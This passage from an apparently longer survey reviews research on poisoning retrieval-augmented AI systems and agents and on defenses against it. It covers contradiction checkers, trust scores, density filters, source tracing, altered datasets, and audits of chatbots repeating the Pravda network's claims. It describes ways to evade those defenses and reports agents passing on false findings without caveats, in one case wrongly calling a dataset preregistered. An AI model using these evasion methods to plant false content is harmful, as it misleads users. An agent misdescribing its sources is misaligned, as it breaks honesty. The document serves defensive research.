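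Many errors come from missing context, such as the date of a claim or which of two namesakes it describes. Semnani and colleagues also saw false alarms when a text reported that two people held opposite beliefs, and when historians interpreted an event differently. An outdated article can also cause a real conflict without any tampering.

### The cost of comparing pairs

Comparing each pair of $n$ claims takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. That is 10 for five passages, 325 for the 26 refund claims and about 5 billion for a knowledge base with 100,000 claims. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that judging 5,000 pairs with a language model costs $34. At that price, 5 billion pairs would cost about $34 million.

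Comparing each claim with only its 20 closest matches would reduce this to 2 million pairs and about $13,600, but the checker would miss any conflict between claims that the search did not match. Checking only new claims as they arrive costs about 14 cents per claim.

### Two systems for conflicting passages

ConflictRAG avoids most of this work by checking only the five passages retrieved for a question. A small classifier compares the embeddings of each pair, and a language model checks the pairs for which the classifier's confidence is low. The classifier classified 73% of the pairs without the language model.

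The main detection test used 500 questions, and GPT-4o had inserted conflicts into the passages for 375 of them. The system, which combines a small classifier with a language model, classified 90.8% of pairs correctly, with a precision of 92.1%, a recall of 85.6% and an F1 score of 88.7%. The language model alone was more accurate, at 95.1%, but cost $34 instead of $12.80. The classifier alone reached 89.2% at almost no cost, so adding the language model raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points.

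Wang, Li and colleagues also tested the detector on AmbigQA, where its F1 score was 83.4%. AmbigQA's original questions are ambiguous, so retrieved passages may disagree without any of them being wrong. The researchers did not test ConflictRAG on deliberate poisoning. Conflicts that GPT-4o inserts on request may also be easier to find than an attacker's, and Yang and colleagues found that moderate contradictions often did more harm than obvious ones.

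The precision would be much lower in a collection with few conflicts. The published figures imply that about 42% of the tested pairs conflicted and that the system wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If 3.3% of pairs conflicted, the rate for individual facts in Wikipedia, only about a third of the system's flags would be correct.

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EvidentialRAG*, turn conflict into a measure of uncertainty. A small language model extracts the answer that each passage supports, merges answers that differ only in wording, and scores the evidence for each. If a passage provides evidence $e_j$ for answer $j$, and there are $M$ possible answers, the system's belief in that answer and its remaining uncertainty are

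$$b_j = \frac{e_j}{M + \sum_i e_i}, \qquad u = \frac{M}{M + \sum_i e_i}$$

Suppose one refund passage provides evidence of 8 for "30 days" and another provides evidence of 8 for "180 days". With two possible answers, each passage has a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The conflict $K$ between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The system moves 60% of this conflict into the combined uncertainty:

$$U = u_1 u_2 + 0.6\,K = 0.04 + 0.384 = 0.424$$

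The system answers directly if $U$ is below 0.35, explains that the sources disagree if $U$ is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to give a definite answer if $U$ is higher. In this example, it would report the disagreement. But if both passages gave the 180-day limit, $K$ would be zero and $U$ only 0.04, so the system would give the false answer directly.

Hossain and colleagues tested EvidentialRAG on questions from the CRAG benchmark with unreliable or contradictory evidence. It made unsupported or contradicted statements in 34.8% of its responses, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an earlier system. It acknowledged the disagreement in 51.2% of the conflicting cases, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG. In a separate check of 100 passages, EvidentialRAG extracted claims correctly 91.4% of the time.

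They also used ConflictQA, a benchmark in which the supplied text contradicts what a model learned in training. Most earlier research on conflicts studied this kind of contradiction and did not compare documents with each other, according to *ConflictScore*. Hossain and colleagues did not test deliberate poisoning either, and they warn that the model that extracts claims may behave differently when an attacker has influenced the retrieved text.

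### Setting an alarm threshold

Even a perfect checker would need a threshold. Suppose 3.3% of claims normally conflict with another claim, as in Wikipedia. Among 1,000 claims, an operator should expect 33 conflicts. If each claim has the same independent chance of a conflict, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.033 \times 0.967} \approx 5.6$$

An alarm set three standard deviations above the average would sound at about 50. Five planted claims would raise the expected count to about 38, or to 43 if each also brought one genuine claim into conflict, so the alarm would probably not sound.

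Checking each topic separately is far more sensitive. In a topic with 20 claims, the expected number of conflicts is 0.66, and the chance of five or more is about 0.0004. The refund attack, with 10 conflicts among 26 claims, would trigger an alarm set at five conflicts. However, a knowledge base with 10,000 such topics would produce about four false alarms.

The alarm's sensitivity also depends on how often the knowledge base repeats the truth. One false refund claim would conflict with four genuine ones, and these five claims would be just enough to trigger the alarm. If only one genuine claim stated the refund limit, only two claims would conflict and the alarm would not trigger. Lowering the threshold to two would catch this case but would also flag about 14% of clean topics.

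All these figures assume that conflicts are independent, which they usually are not. A conflict involves at least two claims, and one change of policy can make a dozen old articles wrong at once. Some subjects also have more errors than others. The table shows how many of 10,000 clean topics would trigger an alarm set at five conflicts under different assumptions.

| Assumption | False alarms |
|---|---|
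| Each claim has an independent 3.3% chance of a conflict | 4 |
| Claims come in pairs, and each pair has a 3.3% chance of a conflict | 36 |
| An automatic checker independently flags 6.3% of claims | About 70 |
| The chance is 15% in one topic out of ten and 2% in the others | About 170 |

The average rate of real conflicts is about 3.3% in the first, second and fourth rows, but the number of false alarms differs by a factor of more than 40. The third row uses the rate at which Semnani and colleagues' system flagged random Wikipedia facts, before human reviewers rejected about half of the flags. An operator without reviewers would have to start from that higher rate.

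Setting a reliable threshold requires knowing how conflicts cluster, and nobody appears to have measured this in a company's knowledge base. Running-sum tests could help detect a slow increase in conflicts, but they would need the same information.

### Tests with planted passages

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) tested contradiction checking against deliberate poisoning. The system answers the question separately from each of ten retrieved passages and uses a classifier to find answers that contradict each other. It then keeps the largest group of passages whose answers do not conflict. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages.

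On 100 questions about recent news, the researchers planted one false passage among the ten. Without the defense, Mistral 7B answered 43% of the questions correctly when the false passage ranked first and 17% when it ranked last. With the defense, it answered 70% correctly in both cases. Contradiction checking can therefore work well against a single false passage if several genuine passages answer the question.

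The method relies on most passages being genuine. Shen and colleagues prove that, with a perfect classifier, the largest consistent group contains exactly the genuine passages if fewer than half of all passages are false. For an imperfect classifier, their proof assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are false and that the classifier's errors are independent. In the refund example, the six false passages would form the largest group, and the system would discard the four genuine ones.

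Another of their tests suggests that detecting contradictions was not the only source of protection. The planted passage in this test contained a hidden instruction, and the researchers randomly reversed half of the classifier's decisions so they carried no information. Accuracy was still between 51% and 55%, depending on where the planted passage ranked. Without the defense, it was 49% when the passage ranked first and 12% when it ranked last. Passing fewer passages to the reader model may explain part of the benefit.

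Detecting a contradiction does not ensure that a model will reject the false claim. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to look for contradictions between documents, ignore suspicious text and admit when it did not know the answer. These instructions reduced attack success only from 34% to 24%. Yu and colleagues report that the model sometimes noted a contradiction in its reasoning but endorsed the false claim anyway, and that it answered "I don't know" to 82% of the poisoned questions. The 24% and 82% rates add up to more than 100%, so some responses may have counted in both.

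Their own system keeps the original text away from the model that writes the answer. One model extracts claims from the documents, and another checks how much support each claim has elsewhere and how strongly it affects the answer. The system rejects a claim if

$$I \times (1 - S) > 0.65$$

where $I$ is the claim's influence on the answer and $S$ is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. Across five datasets, this reduced attack success from 27.5% to 2.1%. However, the system also declined to answer 40% of questions when there was no poison. When the researchers planted several documents that supported each other, the false claims passed the check 70.3% of the time.

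### False claims framed as updates

These defenses work best when a false passage openly contradicts the truth. In *PURPOSE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested false claims framed as recent updates, which can be consistent with the older facts. For example, a false claim that the retailer extended its refund window last month does not contradict an article that correctly gave the limit as 30 days last year.

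The researchers planted one passage per question and compared PURPOSE with three earlier attacks. They used three question sets, five reader models and three methods for resolving conflicts, which gave 45 settings. PURPOSE had the highest success rate in 35 of them. Its results varied widely, as the table shows for Natural Questions and AstuteRAG, a method that compares the retrieved passages with the model's own knowledge.

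| Reader model | Best earlier attack | PURPOSE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 7% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 11% |

These rates include answers that treated both the true and the false claim as plausible. The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.2 looks resistant here, but the attack succeeded on 76% of the same questions when GPT-5.2 used another method, FaithfulRAG.

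Wang, Zhu and colleagues also had a language model rate how strongly each false passage conflicted with known facts, from 0 for no conflict to 3 for direct conflict. PURPOSE's passages averaged between 1.1 and 1.3 on the three question sets, while those from the earlier attacks averaged between 2.0 and 2.9. This supports the explanation that the attack avoids open conflict. But the evidence is indirect, because the known facts also came from a language model rather than from other passages in the knowledge base. The same model rated the conflicts and wrote the false passages.

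An operator could make the checker stricter by having it ignore dates, but it would then flag every genuine policy change as well as the false refund update. If the checker takes dates into account, it may accept both. Some ways of resolving conflicts could favor the attacker. For example, when ConflictRAG classifies a disagreement between two passages as the result of their different dates, it prioritizes the newer one. Nobody has tested PURPOSE against ConflictRAG.

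Wang, Zhu and colleagues call contradiction checking "necessary but insufficient" and recommend verifying where a claimed update came from and when it took effect.

### Which side is false

A contradiction does not show which claim is false, so Xu, Lin and colleagues needed extra information to clean a corrupted collection with their method. They added three false passages for each of many genuine documents, and these passages made up 44% of the top search results on HotpotQA. To clean the collection, they gave the program a correct version of every affected document and had it remove the three passages that most strongly contradicted each one. This reduced the false passages' share to 2%, but a company with such a reliable reference for every subject would have little need for the contradiction rate.

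Without a reference, a system has to judge conflicting sources by other signs. ConflictRAG scores each source's authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with other sources. On 200 factual conflicts, it chose the same source as human reviewers 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a language model choosing directly. None of those conflicts came from an attacker trying to make a false source look authoritative and recent.

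A false claim raises no contradiction if nothing else in the knowledge base covers its subject. The retailer might launch a product with an unusual warranty, and the first passage about it could be false. That passage would slightly lower the contradiction rate by adding a claim without adding a conflict. In EvidentialRAG, a lone passage with the same evidence score of 8 would have an uncertainty of 1/9, or 0.11, and the system would answer directly. Cordon-MAS would probably reject the claim for lack of support, but it would treat a true first report the same way.

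## Experiments that combine indicators or trace a wrong answer to its source

Combining indicators could catch attacks that a single indicator misses. For example, a contradiction checker would not flag a false first report about a new product, but the report's origin might still look suspicious. The benefit is smaller when the indicators miss the same attacks. Two checks that each miss 30% of poisoned passages would together miss 9% if their failures were independent, but 30% if the same passages evaded both.

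### Five signals and one trust score

The detector that caught six of 15 poisoned samples for Giri and colleagues is part of a larger "evaluation agent", which checks both the retrieved passages and the finished answer. It looks for five signals in the passages:

- phrases that try to override the model's instructions or openly mark a contradiction
- odd structure, such as too many capital letters or suspicious repetition
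- contradictions between the first and second halves of a passage
- contradictions with the other retrieved passages
- an embedding far from the average of the retrieved passages

These signals produce a probability $P$ that the retrieved text is poisoned, with more weight on passages that match the question closely. The agent then calculates a trust score:

$$T = 0.40\,F + 0.35\,C + 0.25\,(1-P)$$

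$F$ measures how well the passages support the generated answer, and $C$ measures how well they agree with each other. The agent flags the answer if $T$ is below 0.5. Giri and colleagues chose the weights by hand and gave $P$ the lowest one to limit false alarms. They do not give weights for the five signals within $P$.

With these weights, the score would fall by only 0.25 even if poisoning were certain. The agent therefore reduces the whole score by up to 40% when $P$ is above 0.70. For example, a score of 0.59 with a $P$ of 0.9 falls to 0.43, low enough to raise a flag.

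The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Each document contained a question and its correct answer, in 20 to 30 words. The researchers asked 50 questions with clean documents and then asked them again after tampering with 30% of the documents. They also recalculated the results using only some parts of the score. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

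| Parts used | Poisoned samples caught (of 15) | Clean samples flagged (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ only | 0 | 1 |
| $F$ and $C$ | 2 | 3 |
| $P$ only | 8 | 2 |
| All three, without the extra reduction | 2 | 0 |
| All three, with the extra reduction | 6 | 0 |

Adding $F$ and $C$ to the poison detector removed two false alarms but also two correct detections. With so few poisoned samples, it is hard to say which version is better. The researchers did not remove the five signals one at a time, so it is unclear whether five work better than one or two.

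Results also varied with the subject and the reader model. On TruthfulQA, the agent caught 53% of the passages with an added contradiction and none of those with a swapped name or number. On a set of 40 secure-coding rules, it caught none of the contradictions but seven of 12 swaps, and it wrongly flagged 17 of 68 clean samples. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, its accuracy was 12 points lower than if it had flagged nothing. Changing the reader model from Llama 3.3 70B to Qwen 3.5 35B had a similar effect, because Qwen's cautious phrasing made its answers look less well supported.

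The refund attack would probably raise this trust score, because three quarters of the weight is on measures that source convergence improves. Suppose the retriever returns five of the six false passages and the assistant answers "180 days". The passages all support the answer and agree with each other, so $F$ and $C$ might both be 0.9. $P$ averaged about 0.32 for passages with swapped details, which would give a trust score of about 0.85.

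### Word density and related features

A poisoned passage must both match the question and push a particular answer. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) therefore expected such passages to contain unusually many words related to the question and that answer.

Their filter, FilterRAG, first has a small language model answer the question from each passage alone. It then calculates

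$$D = \frac{\text{occurrences of words related to the question or that answer}}{\text{number of distinct words in the passage}}$$

and removes the passage if $D$ is 0.2 or more. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, gives a trained classifier four features: $D$, the top half of the fraction by itself, the probability of the small model's answer, and perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text.

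The table shows attack success rates with GPT-4 as the reader model. The last column shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer when the knowledge base contained no poison.

| Dataset | No defense | FilterRAG | ML-FilterRAG | No poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90.0% | 9.0% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| MS MARCO | 82.4% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Natural Questions | 87.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

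Both filters brought the rate almost down to its level without poison. Edemacu and colleagues tested them on three datasets, with an attacker who could see the retriever's internal settings and with one who could not. In five of these six comparisons, the classifier, which used the extra features, let through a larger share of poisoned passages than the single-feature filter did. But it usually discarded fewer clean passages, and the system's answers were more accurate with it in 22 of 24 comparisons.

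The tests also favored the filters. Each question came with exactly two poisoned and two clean passages. In a real system, most questions would retrieve no poison, so wrongly discarding clean text would matter more. On MS MARCO, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 removed nearly all the remaining poison but reduced accuracy from 84% to 62%.

Edemacu and colleagues tested both filters only against PoisonedRAG, and they trained the classifier on similar passages for the same 100 questions. PoisonedRAG's passages often contain a copy of the question, which directly raises $D$. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the copied question, the retriever still found most of the passages. Removing it would lower both $D$ and its numerator, which would weaken two of the classifier's four features. Edemacu and colleagues did not test this change.

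A longer passage could also evade the density check. If 12 of a passage's 40 distinct words are related words, $D$ is 0.30 and FilterRAG removes it. Adding 40 distinct unrelated words lowers $D$ to 0.15, and the passage stays. A genuine help article that gives the refund limit in one short sentence might be dense enough for the filter to remove.

### Research agents and poisoned datasets

Combining checks worked better when the system could look for evidence outside the suspicious item. *Distributed Denial of Science* tested this with AI agents that search for public datasets and analyze them. The researchers altered existing datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and added misleading descriptions. For example, a genuine dataset of traffic stops in Philadelphia ended in 2018, and they added invented records up to 2024. They kept the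 altered datasets in private repositories that looked public to the agents.

Three agents, Codex (running GPT-5.5), Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7), then researched these subjects. Their instructions did not mention the altered datasets. Across 450 runs, the agents downloaded the altered dataset 84% of the time and presented its false findings without any caveat 50% of the time. They noticed a problem in only 6% of runs. In one case, an agent wrongly described the altered dataset as preregistered.

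When agents had both the genuine and the altered version of a dataset, they sometimes questioned the genuine one. Some altered datasets came with descriptions that criticized the originals, so finding a contradiction did not necessarily help agents tell which version was genuine.

#### The five-part audit

The researchers then gave the agents an audit with five separate checks:

- whether credible papers use the dataset
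- how popular it is, judged by signs such as downloads
- whether it contains statistical anomalies, such as impossible values
- whether it is consistent with related datasets
- whether someone may have manipulated it deliberately

The agent combined the results into one risk rating. The researchers compared this audit with the original instructions and with a milder measure, telling the agent to behave like a rigorous scientist. They ran each condition 150 times.

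| Result | Original instructions | Scientist instructions | Scientist instructions and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False results got through, with or without a caveat | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged the altered dataset | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

With the audit, no run presented the false findings without a caveat.

Consistency with related datasets weighed most in the agents' own verdicts, and statistical anomalies came second (odds ratios of about 648 and 145).

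Agents with the audit flagged the altered dataset in 116 of 150 runs. They recognized deliberate manipulation in 88 of those runs and blamed errors in method or reporting in the other 28. They also recommended against using a genuine dataset in three cases, a reported false-positive rate of 2.0%. Real statistical anomalies in the datasets caused all three false alarms. The study does not report how accurately each check identified altered datasets, and it did not repeat the audit with one check removed. Its results therefore support using the audit as a whole, but not ranking the checks by how well they detect poisoning.

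#### Combining agents that make different mistakes

The three agents often disagreed about whether an altered dataset was suspicious. Even with the audit, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.16), so combining them was useful. Counting a dataset as flagged if any agent flagged it raised detection from 77.3% to 96%, compared with almost 99% if their misses had been completely independent. This rule would presumably also cause more false alarms.

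An attacker might be able to weaken several of the audit's checks at once by publishing several datasets with the same false trend, which could make them appear consistent with related data, and by inflating their download counts. The researchers did not test such an attack. They planted only one altered version of a dataset at a time, and each had a genuine original for comparison.

### Tracing a reported wrong answer

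Some systems look for poison only after someone reports a wrong answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, RAGOrigin, which starts with the user's question and the wrong answer. In the refund example, these would be "How long is the refund window?" and "180 days".

**Narrowing the candidates.** RAGOrigin ranks all passages by their similarity to the question and divides them into groups of five. A language model answers the question from each group in turn, and a second model judges whether its answer matches the reported wrong one. RAGOrigin stops when only half of the groups tested so far have reproduced the error. If the first group contained five false refund passages, the model would answer "180 days". If the next group contained the sixth false passage and four genuine ones, the model might answer "30 days". If so, RAGOrigin would stop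 with ten candidates.

**Scoring responsibility.** Each candidate $u$ receives three scores. They measure how close its embedding is to the question's, how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the passage, and how probable the wrong answer becomes when the model has only that passage. RAGOrigin converts the scores to a common scale and averages them:

$$R(u) = \frac{z_{\text{similarity}}(u) + z_{\text{question}}(u) + z_{\text{answer}}(u)}{3}$$

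Genuine refund passages would match the question about as well as the false ones, so the third score would probably contribute most to telling them apart. It would be high for passages with the 180-day figure and low for those with the 30-day figure.

RAGOrigin clusters the candidate passages into two groups by their average scores and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned. Nobody has to set a threshold or know in advance how many passages are poisoned.

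#### Accuracy and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against nine attacks on five question sets, usually with five poisoned passages per question. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean candidates and missed at most about 1% of poisoned ones. After the researchers removed the passages it flagged, the attacks succeeded on at most 1% of the questions. Tracing one wrong answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees.

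Combining the scores helped in this case. On Natural Questions, single scores were between 89% and 100% accurate, depending on the attack, while the combined score was between 98% and 100% accurate. The single scores missed very few poisoned passages, but some wrongly flagged up to 15% of the clean ones.

The choice of candidates mattered even more. When RAGOrigin considered only the top five passages, its accuracy fell to between 20% and 68% for six of the nine attacks. This is probably because the clustering program always creates two groups. If all five candidates are poisoned, it will label some of them clean.

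#### The need for an honest report

RAGOrigin can't find an attack that nobody has noticed. A customer who believes the 180-day limit has no reason to report it, at least until the retailer refuses a refund.

The clustering program would label one group as poisoned even if there were no poison. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the model the same question without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from the model. They report that this check identified 97% of wrong answers that occurred without an attack. It would not help with an outdated refund article, because the model could not have produced that private detail by itself. RAGOrigin might correctly identify the article as the source of the error but wrongly label it as poison.

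False reports are the more serious problem. If an attacker reported the correct answer, "30 days", as wrong, RAGOrigin would search for the passages that led to it and could label all four genuine ones as poisoned. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend that a person verify reports before anyone deletes documents.

### When one change weakens several signals

RAGOrigin's signals are hard to avoid because a successful attack depends on most of them. A poisoned passage that matches the question less closely may not be retrieved, and one that makes the wrong answer less likely may not change the response. Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks designed with full knowledge of RAGOrigin. The attacks added genuine text, poison aimed at another question, or character sequences chosen to lower two of the three scores. RAGOrigin's accuracy on Natural Questions stayed at 97% or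 higher. The researchers did not try to lower the third score, embedding similarity, because that would have made the attack less effective.

An attacker can leave out strange formatting or a copied question much more easily. Adding more such signals may do little against someone who knows about them. Yu and colleagues make a similar criticism of filters that try to remove poison before it reaches the reader model. They cite Confundo, an attack that trains a language model to write poison that still works after a system has reranked and paraphrased the passages.

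Even a signal based on a passage's influence can fail when poisoned passages support each other. *RAGuard* (2026) removes one retrieved passage at a time and measures how much the answer changes. If five passages all state the 180-day limit, removing one will hardly change the answer. *RAGuard* identifies this as its main known weakness and proposes repeating the test after each removal, but has not measured whether that works. The agreement among the five passages would make the attack easier to detect with a check for source convergence, but harder to detect by removing one passage at a time.

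The four indicators depend on each other in similar ways. No one appears to have tested them together, so the table shows what the refund example suggests.

| Change to the refund attack | Shallow provenance | Source convergence | Drift in embeddings | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false passage instead of six | Unchanged | Disappears | Shrinks | Falls from 38% to 24% |
| Presenting the new limit as a recent update | Unchanged, unless someone looks for the announcement | Unchanged | Little change | May fall to zero if the checker considers dates |
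| Adding all six passages from a trusted staff account | Weakens | Remains if the monitor counts passages, disappears if it counts authors | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Changing the limit in the policy itself from an approved account | Disappears | Disappears | Little change | Falls to 20% if the other three genuine passages remain |

An attacker who inserts only one poisoned passage weakens three indicators at once, but in the experiments by Zou and colleagues this also roughly halved the attack's success. Provenance is useful alongside the text-based indicators because rewriting a passage or reducing the number of copies does not make its source more trustworthy. To weaken provenance as well, the attacker needs access to a trusted account or channel.

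An attacker with that access could eventually evade all four indicators by editing the policy once. The other three passages would contradict the new limit only until an employee updated them to match.

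## Evidence from the open web and deployed assistants

On the open web, an attacker often needs no trusted account, because anyone can comment on a forum thread or edit a wiki article that AI assistants read. Evidence about these attacks comes from simulations, audits of public assistants, and reports of real attempts. In a simulation, researchers control what an AI agent reads and can measure how often false text changes its answers, but not how often anyone tries this. An audit can find false claims in an assistant's answers without showing who put them in its sources or why. Reports from security teams and moderators confirm that real attempts occur, but rarely show whether they succeed.

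### Simulated changes to pages that agents already read

A deep-research agent breaks a question into many web searches and writes a report from the results. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech tested whether changing a single page could influence the reports on a whole topic. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and local restaurants, to three open-source agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink.

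Between 16.7% and 23.4% of the URLs that the agents retrieved belonged to sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. Many of these pages came up repeatedly. OmniThink, for example, retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 questions comparing two products. The researchers chose topics where people rely on community advice, so the share is probably lower for other subjects.

To simulate an attack, a program intercepted the search results on their way to the agent. If a chosen page was among them, the program added about 13 words recommending a fictional product or service. Nobody posted anything on a live site. An attack of this kind has to succeed twice, since the altered text must reach the agent and the agent must then use it:

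$$\Pr(\text{mention}) = \Pr(\text{exposure}) \times \Pr(\text{mention} \mid \text{exposure})$$

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page: altered text reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| One page: product mentioned if the text reached the agent | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| One page: product mentioned, all reports | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Three pages: product mentioned if the text reached the agent | 61.9% | 52.4% | 41.7% |
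| Three pages: product mentioned, all reports | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |

The highest figures, 38% to 51% for one page and up to 62% for several, count only reports for which the agent received the altered text. Across all reports, changing one page succeeded 22% to 37% of the time. Agents that received the text mentioned a fictional roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of their reports, but a fictional cryptocurrency in at most 30%.

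Giving the agents whole Reddit threads instead of short search extracts offered only limited protection. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of three threads, and the product still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports, even though the added text made up less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved.

A real attack might achieve lower rates. The researchers targeted the pages that each agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs, which an outsider could only estimate by searching. They also assumed that moderators would leave the comment in place. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old model that may be easier to fool than current ones. The researchers did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false text on the real web. But they found that 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations led to user-written sites, compared with three of 748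 in OpenAI's equivalent.

Zhang and colleagues tested some defenses but none of the four indicators. Three measures of how natural a text reads barely separated altered extracts from genuine ones, with a best AUROC of 67.5%. The altered extracts read more smoothly than the genuine ones, so a filter for awkward writing would remove genuine posts first. Blocking all user-written sites stopped the attack and lowered an automated quality rating only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that this rating may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience.

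### Fake brands with fake supporting evidence

Companies already write web content to get AI systems to retrieve and cite it, a practice called generative engine optimization. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined a dishonest version of this in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. Their September benchmark uses a stored collection of 72,039 real web pages instead of live search. They added 770 pages promoting invented brands and put 120 shopping questions to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

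The planted pages came in three versions. The first only asserted that the brand was good, the second put the claim in a natural-looking guide or review, and the third added apparent support such as ratings, certificates and customer feedback. The brands, the underlying claims and the number of pages were the same in all three.

The benchmark records what the agent does at several points:

- **Exposure** means that the agent saw a planted search result or page that named the fake brand.
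- **Verification** means that it searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that the researchers had not planted.
- **Recovery** means that it first accepted the brand, then verified the claim and did not endorse the brand in its final answer.

Agents given ordinary instructions verified the brand in only about 2% of the cases where they were exposed to it. Warning them about manipulated content raised this to about 17%. The table gives the results with the warning.

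| | Plain assertion | Natural-looking context | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified the brand | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.2% |
| Endorsed the brand in the final answer | 28.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% |
| Recovered after accepting and verifying it | 9 of 11 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 |

The agents checked equally often at each level but endorsed the fake brand more often when it appeared to have support. The recovery figures come from only 23 cases, too few to show whether agents also became worse at correcting themselves. Models differed widely. When the brand appeared to have support, Kimi K3 endorsed it in 18.8% of cases even after the warning, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 60.3%.

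Bi and colleagues call the overall pattern a "corroboration trap". The number of planted pages never changed, so a monitor that counted sources would have given the same reading for all three versions, including the most persuasive one. Tracing a claimed certificate to its issuer might have exposed the fraud, but the researchers did not test this separately.

The paper also describes a demonstration on the live web. In March 2026, a televised consumer-protection investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials. Several chatbots then listed Apollo-9 among their top recommendations. The method can therefore work outside a simulation, although one broadcast is not enough to estimate its success rate.

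### The Pravda network and two explanations for its presence

The best-known audits concern the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), NewsGuard concluded that the network's material was meant for chatbots to retrieve rather than for people to read.

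The network's output is consistent with this explanation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, spreading 207 false claims. A Czech article, Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, describes an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR, which found that the network's German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years and that 80% of their sources were Telegram channels. However, chatbots cited the network for only two of 30 questions in NDR's own test.

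In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that chatbots cite these sites mainly because few reliable sources cover the subject, a situation known as a data void. On April 22, 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and collected 416 answers.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Separately, 34 answers (8%) cited the Pravda network, but only four of these used it to support a false claim. All 34 came from the ten questions about narrow claims with little coverage elsewhere, rather than the three about widely debunked claims.

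Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard's audit for not publishing all of its questions and for counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation. These objections weaken the 33% figure, but the newer results do not rule out deliberate flooding. A propagandist who floods the web would succeed most on subjects that nobody else covers, so both explanations predict the same pattern. Riddle Russia, a publication on Russian affairs, treats them as compatible. *AI and Data Voids*, by NewsGuard editor Sadeghi (2025), also describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in coverage.

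Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing equally obscure subjects on which the network has published different amounts, or by asking the same questions before and after it publishes. None of these audits ran either test, and neither test would reveal the publishers' intentions.

### Later audits and the choice of questions

Audits in 2026 reported very different rates of contested or false claims, partly because they chose different questions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately selected subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of another 128.

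The assistants did not always endorse the claims they repeated. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated one, and Claude in 28%, or roughly 34% and 20% of all answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated one, compared with 20% for Mistral.

One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral answered it eight times, with responses ranging from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting that ministry, in effect tracing several apparent sources to a single origin.

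GDI also tested a filter that excluded 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the filter and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13, and the sample was too small to show whether the filter had any effect on agreement. The numbers may be similar because a claim can remain on other sites after a filter removes its best-known publishers.

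NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run with NewsGuard, that put 30 English questions to six chatbots in mid-July 2026. The questions covered 15 Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives that NewsGuard had already fact-checked. About three quarters of the answers clearly debunked the narrative. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but AI summaries above search results did so more often.

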